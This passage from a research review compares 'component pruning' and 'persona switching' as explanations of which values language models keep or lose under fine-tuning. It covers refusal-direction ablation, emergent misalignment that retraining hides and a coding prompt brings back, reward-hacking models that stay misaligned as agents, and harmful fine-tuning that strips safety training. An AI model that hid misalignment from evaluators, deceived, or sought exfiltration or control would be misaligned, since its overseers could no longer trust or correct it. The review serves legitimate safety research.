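If a value can return while its original component is still disabled, quick recovery doesn't prove that the component survived. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this by disabling refusal themselves. They found the direction *d* that separates activations on harmful requests from activations on harmless ones, and edited the weights so that the network could no longer write along it:

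$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

With *a* set to 1, the edit removes the direction completely, much as Nadaf removed the persona subspace from activations. The researchers used the full edit on three Llama models and a partial edit, whose strength varied by layer, on the other two.

They then fine-tuned every parameter on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that about one in a thousand of its answers is a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

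| Model | Original | After the edit | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR, 10.7 billion | 60% | 4% | 62% |

Refusal largely returned, but the edit stayed in place. Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, including runs that used reinforcement learning or targeted answer length. The weights changed more along the refusal direction than along random directions, but almost none of this change restored the old pattern.

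The models' new refusals relied on a different mechanism from the original, although the refusal rates alone might have suggested that the original had survived. Glass and colleagues did not trace the new mechanism, so it could have used existing circuits or new ones. They also did not test whether removing the same direction again would stop the new refusals.

Quick recovery is evidence that something useful survived the edit, but it doesn't identify which component did. In the experiment, the edit removed one link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and the rest of the mechanism probably survived. The partial edits also left some of the original signal, which training could have amplified. The two models with partial edits recovered most, although they differ from the Llama models in other ways. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network can quickly rebuild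 a value from nothing.

### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

A model can also seem to recover when its bad behaviour has only become harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions and scored about the same as the original model on TruthfulQA. When the system prompt required answers in a Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

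This effect is real but small. The 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, with a hundred answers to each, in three training runs), and they came mostly from two of the questions. Before any repair, prompts that resembled the coding data had raised misalignment in Betley's model from 20% to 65%. The chat training, which was not about code, therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the misalignment in coding contexts too.

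The template had a much larger effect on the models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. It brought out misaligned answers 22.3% of the time even when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. In a mixture, the insecure code keeps reinforcing bad behaviour in coding contexts while the chat reinforces good behaviour elsewhere, so the model can fit both by learning when to misbehave. Training on chat after the insecure code puts less pressure on the model to keep behaving differently in the two contexts.

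Dubiński and colleagues also describe a case in which later training left much more misalignment behind. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training, mostly on chat-like prompts, to models that had become misaligned by learning to cheat on tasks. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models worked as agents.

These results suggest that retraining can hide a harmful persona without removing it. When the right cue appears, the misbehaviour covers many subjects, including some unrelated to code, so it is more than a habit of writing insecure programs. However, the researchers did not test whether a full set of traits returned together.

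A reminder of the old context does not always bring back the old behaviour. When Luo and colleagues gave their network the first half of a sequence containing deleted expansions, it still completed the sequence almost entirely with permitted ones. In their grammar, however, the choice of expansion in one place is independent of the choice in another. In human writing, a cruel remark early in a text makes another more likely. Training on human writing therefore favours learning which behaviours go together and which contexts they belong to.

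### Which versions of each explanation remain

Complete deletion is a poor explanation for the loss of refusal in short fine-tunes. It doesn't explain why the refusal signal still rises inside Guo and colleagues' model, or why ten examples are enough to restore refusal. Two narrower forms of deletion are still possible. Training could destroy one link in the mechanism, which the network could then replace, or it could run long enough for noise to erode the representations themselves.

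The evidence on refusal best fits bypassing, in which the components that recognise harm and favour refusal remain, but compliance outweighs them near the output. Like component pruning, bypassing explains the loss of a particular behaviour, but it doesn't require the behaviour's parameters to be gone.

The remaining persona-switching explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model's persona depends on context. This can explain why models behave well in chat but badly in a Python template, and why correct health advice could improve answers on unrelated subjects.

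Researchers could distinguish bypassing from persona switching by measuring more than one value as the model recovers. If fine-tuning bypassed refusal alone, ten safety examples should restore refusal and leave other damaged values mostly unchanged. If it changed the model's character, the same ten examples should also improve the model's honesty and concern for animals.

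## Which explanation better predicts the values that survive further training

Supporters of either explanation can usually account for a value's quick return after it happens. Predicting which values a dataset will damage is harder. Each explanation needs a quantity that researchers can measure before training or at its very start, and the two quantities must lead to different predictions.

### What to measure before training

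If component pruning is right, the damage to a value depends on how far the new training disturbs the parameters that value uses. The Fisher information formula expresses this, but it requires the finished parameter change, so Springer and colleagues could calculate their overlap scores only after fine-tuning. A forecast has to use the starting model. One simple method is to compare the direction in which the new data push that model's parameters with the direction in which a small push would most harm refusal or honesty. The more closely the two directions agree, the more damage the first training steps should do.

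If persona switching is right, the damage depends on how strongly the new data point towards a character who lacks the value. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors make this measurable. Their projection difference compares the training answers with the answers that the model would have given to the same requests:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left(h(u_i,a_i)-h(u_i,\hat a_i)\right)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

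Here *u* is a request, *a* the training answer, *â* the model's own answer, *h* the average activation over an answer and *v* the persona vector. If the training answers average 1.4 along the vector for evil and the model's own answers average 1.1, the projection difference is 0.3. The subtraction matters because a request for a murder mystery might raise both numbers, whatever the author's character.

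According to Seawell and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning shifts traits predictably, and shifts them more when the data resemble the trait. This is useful for screening data, but it is a weak test of persona switching, because almost any account of learning predicts that a model trained on flattering answers will flatter. Persona switching makes riskier predictions about traits that the data do not display, such as concern for animals in a model trained on flattery.

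Testing that would mean following many traits at once. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes seven trait directions from a model before fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, it measures how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along each direction. This method can detect a change of character early, but only once the change has begun.

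### Concern for animals after two kinds of training

Seawell and colleagues' experiment looks like a good test. Their Llama model first learned concern for animals from 3,000 synthetic examples. After further training on 5,000 general helpfulness examples from Dolly, its English ANIMA score fell from 60.2% to 35.7%. A copy trained on 5,000 coding examples instead scored slightly higher than before, but the change was small enough to be chance.

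Component pruning predicts this order if general advice and concern for animals depend on the same parameters while code depends mostly on others. Persona switching also predicts it. Suppose a writer who cares about animals would leave their welfare out of a typical Dolly answer 98% of the time, and an indifferent writer 99% of the time. Each answer that omits it then favors the indifferent writer by a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, which compounds over a few thousand examples and makes the indifferent persona dominant. Both writers are equally likely to write a given correct sorting function, so the ratio for code is 1.

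The two explanations give different predictions for datasets that Seawell and colleagues did not try. The table shows how much concern for animals each one predicts the model will lose.

| Training data | Component pruning | Persona switching |
|---|---|---|
| General advice from a writer who cares about animals | Large loss | Little loss |
| General advice from an indifferent writer | Large loss | Large loss |
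| Ordinary code | Little loss | Little loss |
| Code with cruel remarks about animals in the comments | Little loss | Large loss |

Dolly and the coding data correspond roughly to the middle two rows, where the predictions agree.

The experiment may also have measured more than concern for animals. It used 30 English questions and one model. After helpfulness training, the score on ANIMA's control questions fell from 56% to 22% (33 points before rounding), a larger drop than in the overall score. Two of the twenty answers the researchers inspected from this model were partly garbled. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that the low control score is consistent with a broad loss of ability.

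The style of the answers may also affect the scores. When a farmer asked how to manage wild horses, the helpfulness-trained model listed culling, fencing, permits and costs, and scored 0%. The coding-trained model also suggested culling but mentioned ethical objections, fertility control and adoption, and scored 100%. A brief, practical answer leaves less room to acknowledge that an animal can suffer. Comparing answers of the same length would help distinguish a change in values from a change in style.

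The broader test of moral reasoning, MORU, gives conflicting results. In a run with only English questions, the coding-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 percentage points. In another run that added Malay and Hindi, its lead on the 67 English questions was 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. The ANIMA result is steadier. The coding-trained model also scored higher on ANIMA's non-English questions (48.6% to 22.9%), although all the later training was in English.

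Reinforcement learning lowered the English ANIMA score to 15.4% with helpfulness data and to 30.3% with coding data, so coding data did not protect the value here. The two runs used different reward models, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Seawell and colleagues attribute the greater damage to more intense parameter updates, but their settings suggest otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, which could move a parameter by roughly 0.0125 if every step went the same way. Reinforcement learning used 1,500 prompts with three answers each, in batches of four, so it took at most 1,125 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000005, those steps could move a parameter by about 0.006. If the damage came from the parameter changes, their direction must have mattered more than their size.

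### Teaching a value before fine-tuning

Later training that has nothing to do with a value can still make it fade, which researchers call wash-out. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether the way a model learned a value affects how well the value resists wash-out. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that Chloe Li and colleagues had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, partly to make the model less self-interested. One had learned only from example answers, while the other had first trained on synthetic documents based on the philosophy.

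The researchers trained both versions further on generic questions and answers and measured how often each misbehaved in scenarios involving murder or exfiltration (secretly sending something out of a system). At its worst point, the version trained only on example answers had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen, and the version that had seen the documents first had lost 39%. If the original model misbehaved 43% of the time and value training had cut this to 10%, those losses would raise the rates to about 39% and 23%.

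Component pruning could explain the difference if the documents spread the value over more parameters. Persona switching could explain it if the documents made impermanence part of the Assistant's character and the example answers taught only a habit. A simpler possibility is that the second version had more training in the value. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of training and uses only one run of each version.

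The value may have faded because the generic answers came from Qwen itself, before it learned the philosophy. That model misbehaved in about 40–46% of the scenarios. If a model learns from examples what kind of character wrote them, these answers would move it back toward the original character, even when they are about cooking or grammar. Repeating the experiment with generic answers written by the value-trained model would test this. Persona switching predicts much less fading with those answers, while component pruning gives little reason to expect a change.

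The timing of the generic data mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 of Qwen's own answers into the value training from the start, the model misbehaved 4% of the time. In an earlier run that used such data only after the value training, it misbehaved 41% of the time, about as often as the original model. Mixing the data keeps reinforcing the value while the model learns everything else, so the result favours regular use as an explanation of which values last.

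The two explanations make different predictions about one smaller comparison. Starting from a model that had learned the value, the researchers continued training either the same LoRA matrices, a fresh set of LoRA matrices or all the parameters. The value faded most when they trained the same matrices. Component pruning predicts this if those matrices carry the value. The simplest version of persona switching predicts no difference, because the data provide the same evidence in every case. However, new LoRA matrices usually start with no effect and learn slowly at first, so the models in the other runs may have learned less. De la Fuente and Conmy describe these comparisons as suggestive, and most of them rest on a single run.

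### Good examples of AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed mainly in the descriptions of AI in their training text. About 1% of one model's text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

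Before post-training, the added documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The models with and without the added documents then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them, when a system prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour.

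The persona explanation fits this survival well, because the documents are about how AI assistants act. But the documents changed the model's wider personality very little. Scores on traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness were much the same in all the models, though psychopathy and Machiavellianism were lower. Component pruning can also explain the survival. The safety data in post-training dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and power-seeking, so the two may have relied on different parameters.

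Tice and colleagues also tried to attach good behaviour to a different character, an invented entity given a special name in stories. Telling the model that it was this entity lowered misalignment compared with the standard model. This is limited evidence that values belong to particular characters, because the researchers had also removed most other text about AI from this model's training data. In their main experiment, that removal alone had lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%.

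The added documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment, which the inference account can explain. If good pretraining makes a malicious character a hundred times less likely initially, and each bad example favors that character by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, about eleven more bad examples offset the pretraining.

### Whether depth, use or fit makes a value last

Tice and colleagues' result might suggest that values last when a model learns them early. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on a research forum, went further, reporting that models trained further on multiple-choice questions and Python returned to the rates of misalignment they had before post-training. Badly prepared models therefore got worse, while well-prepared ones got better. A footnote later withdrew the claim after a test with about a hundred times as much data gave a negative result.

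The published results do not favour early training either. When documents were added only in the last 1% of base training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout, although the late version used about a tenth as many documents. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised misalignment at first, but after post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, expects pretraining to influence alignment less than post-training does. Tice and colleagues used fairly simple post-training, so their results don't settle whether this is true for the largest models.

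Depth could also mean the amount of training in a value, whenever it happens. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse an idealised agent that keeps count of which conduct its environment has rewarded. With a weak starting assumption, the probability that it follows a rule is roughly

$$P(\text{follow}) = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

where *k* is the number of times that following the rule earned a reward and *m* the number of times that breaking it did. After 1,000 rewards for following the rule, it takes another 1,000 for breaking it before the agent is equally likely to do either. But after only 100, it already breaks the rule about 9% of the time.

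A language model's values do not seem to depend on a simple count of the examples for and against them. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten harmful examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, which surely contained more than ten examples. Brennan and colleagues also find that an agent with finite memory is easier to change, and such an agent may be a closer comparison to a language model.

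The mixed-data experiment better supports frequency of use, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary coding data give a model almost no occasion to show concern for animals, yet Seawell and colleagues' model kept that value through supervised training on code. It lost the value during training on general questions, where animals were more likely to come up. A value seems more likely to be lost when the new data cover related topics without expressing it than when it goes unused.

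No one has yet tested whether a value lasts longer because it fits the rest of the model's character. An experiment could train one model equally on two values, such as honesty and a liking for archaic bird names, and then train it on unrelated data. If the value that fits the Assistant survived better, persona switching would explain why. The researchers would have to check that the two values were equally strong at the start and that the new data had no bearing on either.

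### Forecasts from the first step of training

Nadaf tested a forecast based on the model's parameters. For each question, he took one misaligned and one aligned answer and defined the margin as the log-probability of the first minus that of the second. He then calculated how the first optimiser step on a dataset would change the margin:

$$R_i = \nabla M_i \cdot u, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$$

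*M<sub>i</sub>* is the margin for question *i* and *L* is the training error on the new data. A positive value means the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. These first-step readings had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins had moved up to 375 steps later, so they accounted for about 60% of the variation between groups of related questions.

The predictions succeeded mostly because training moves the margin more easily on some questions than on others. If almost any training moves the margins on three questions by about 1, 2 and 3 units, a reading from the first step will predict the final changes well, whatever the data contain. In Nadaf's experiment, the readings for insecure code and for the classroom version of the same code correlated at 0.99. The insecure version pushed harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of the groups, as the inference account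 predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared.

The forecast is no better at ranking datasets. Harmless chat had a higher cosine similarity to the misaligned answers (0.0233) than insecure code did (0.0192), so anyone using this measure to choose safe data would have rejected the chat before the code.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests why some values move so easily. It tracked how likely models were to name particular animals while they trained on data that expressed no preference for any animal. The probabilities still changed, and those that started higher fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. This is partly because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) described earlier makes very small probabilities slow to change. Before attributing a lost value to either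 explanation, researchers need to know how much it would have changed during training on neutral data.

### Forecasts that choose the training data

Parameter-based forecasts have done better when researchers use them to select examples. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe earlier work by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on these raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for a random hundred. (Guo and colleagues' similar comparison, described earlier, found little difference between selected and random examples.)

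Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and worked better than having a language model read the examples and pick out the unsafe ones.

The examples that He and colleagues' method picked out were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions. Those picked out by Reddy and colleagues' method included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic problems told as stories and direct coding tasks. None of these is much evidence of a malicious author, so the results favour a parameter-based explanation of how harmless data weaken refusal. Refusal could weaken without damaged components, however, because examples that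 open with immediate compliance could also strengthen the response that outweighs refusal near the output. A method called DataShield ranks examples by how far they shift activations along a direction for compliance, much as the projection difference does. Running both methods on the same data would directly compare the two kinds of forecast.

Reddy and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, using random pairs of one insecure and one secure coding example. In a misaligned Mistral model, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to the gradients of the model's harmful answers in 86.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. Because these gradients came from models that were already misaligned, they help explain the link between insecure code and malice but do not predict it.

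For reinforcement learning, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests measuring a third quantity, the reward earned by answers that express a value. It adapts the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which predicts that a trait will spread if the individuals who have it reproduce more. The paper treats answers as individuals and reward as reproduction. If correct answers also happen to be blunt, rewarding correctness makes the model blunter. The predictions agreed with separately measured changes in traits, including the smaller changes later in training. On this view, a value survives if the answers that express it earn at least average reward, whether a component or a whole character produces them.

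### Which questions a misaligned model answers badly

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which questions it will answer badly afterward. For each test question, they measured how strongly the activations lay along 150 directions taken from randomly chosen activations. They then used a simple statistical model to predict the alignment scores after fine-tuning from these measurements. The statistical model explained 20–50% of the variation in scores between held-out questions, using activations from either the pretrained model or the finished chat model.

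This is a real forecast, but it is consistent with both explanations. Questions whose activations resemble those of the training data could use the same components as that data, or they could bring out the same persona. The forecast also concerns differences between questions, so it cannot explain why one dataset does more harm than another when the starting activations are the same for both.

The comparison with the pretrained model is more informative. If fine-tuning only removed the values that post-training had added, the misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained one. Their scores correlated at only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. A simple return to the pretrained model therefore describes the change poorly, though noise in the scores would lower the correlation somewhat.

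Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers caused a smaller amount. The simplest inference account predicts this difference but not the harm from upvoted answers. A general cost of fine-tuning, of the kind that component pruning describes, could explain that harm, and the writer's apparent character could also add to it when the answers are downvoted ones.

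### Whether different values fall together

In the mixture of two characters described earlier, values weaken in fixed proportion to one another as the weight on the bad character increases. Two fine-tunes that cause the same overall misalignment should therefore do the same damage to any given value.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often differ greatly in which kinds they show. Its benchmark uses 3,202 test items to score eight kinds separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and toxic content, and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. The paper compares most of the harmful datasets with good answers to the same requests. It also cites an earlier finding that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on bad advice produces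 directly harmful recommendations.

This rules out the version of persona switching with a single bad character whose weight only rises or falls. Uneven losses are compatible with component pruning, because each dataset disturbs different parameters. They are also compatible with a version of persona switching that has several bad characters, as long as each dataset favours a different one. To be useful for forecasting, either explanation would have to predict the profile of losses from the fine-tuning data. The benchmark would be a good place to test this, although each fine-tune used one training run, and none of the eight behaviours measures concern for animals or willingness to accept correction.

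### Whether a model can still express the opposite value

If fine-tuning changes only the default character, a model should still be able to express the values it has stopped showing by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model to favour one side in everyday decisions. Throughout training, they checked which side each model chose by default and whether it would choose either side when told to.

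The default changed within a small part of the first pass through the data. The formula behind preference-based training helps explain why a default can become so one-sided. It multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by

$$e^{\beta\,\Delta r}$$

where Δ*r* is the difference in reward and β is the pressure of training. If the model starts out evenly divided and the difference is 0.1, it chooses the preferred answer 73% of the time when β is 10 and 99% of the time when β is 50. The other value can therefore almost vanish from ordinary answers while everything needed to express it remains.

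With more training, however, the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. They often failed to recognise which of two answers expressed the opposing value, and this failure, rather than simple refusal, accounted for most of the cases in which they could no longer adopt it. The loss extended to topics excluded from the training data, such as work and family.

Early in training, the results look like a change in the model's default, as persona switching predicts, but later they look more like damage to something the model needs in order to understand the opposing value. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, so part of the early loss was probably a habit of choosing certain options in multiple-choice questions. Their ability to argue for it also declined with further training.

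Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise which answer matched which value. This restored much of the models' ability to adopt the opposing side and left their default mostly unchanged. The result suggests that what a model values by default and what it can express on request depend on partly separate mechanisms. A single score for a lost value can therefore combine a change in the default with a loss of the ability to express that value on request, even though one may appear well before the other.

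### How the predictions compare

The table compares each prediction with what the researchers found. The last column is "No" where both explanations fit the result about equally well.

| Study | Component pruning predicts | Persona switching predicts | Result | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, projection difference | The model learns traits that the data display | Data shift the model towards the traits they point to | Larger shifts when the data resemble the trait | No |
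| Seawell and colleagues, supervised training | Helpfulness data do more damage than code, because of shared parameters | Helpfulness data do more damage than code, because they suggest an indifferent author | Helpfulness data did more damage | No |
| de la Fuente and Conmy, documents first | The value lasts longer if it uses more parameters | The value lasts longer if it belongs to the character | It lasted longer in one run | No |
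| de la Fuente and Conmy, choice of parameters | More fading when training continues on the same LoRA matrices | No difference | More fading with the same matrices | Weakly, for components |
| Tice and colleagues | The value survives if post-training uses other parameters | The value survives as part of the AI character | Most of the benefit survived | No |
| Nadaf, first step | Early gradients predict later change | Insecure code pushes harder than the classroom version | Both, but mostly because some questions move more easily | No |
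| Reddy and colleagues, filtered data | Gradients identify risky examples | Risky examples suggest a bad author | Gradients worked, and many removed examples looked innocent | Partly, against persona switching for refusal |
| Zhang and colleagues, activations before training | Questions that share components with the data suffer most | Questions that bring out the same character suffer most | Activations explained 20–50% of the variation | No |
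| Zhang and colleagues, forum answers | Even good answers can do harm | Only bad answers do harm | Both did harm, and bad answers did more | Partly, for a mixture of the two |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | Uneven losses that depend on the data | The same profile every time, if there is one bad character | Very different profiles at similar overall rates | Only against a single bad character |
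| Dierking and colleagues | The model loses the ability to express the opposite value | The model can still express it on request | It could at first, but less as training continued | Partly, for persona switching early and components later |
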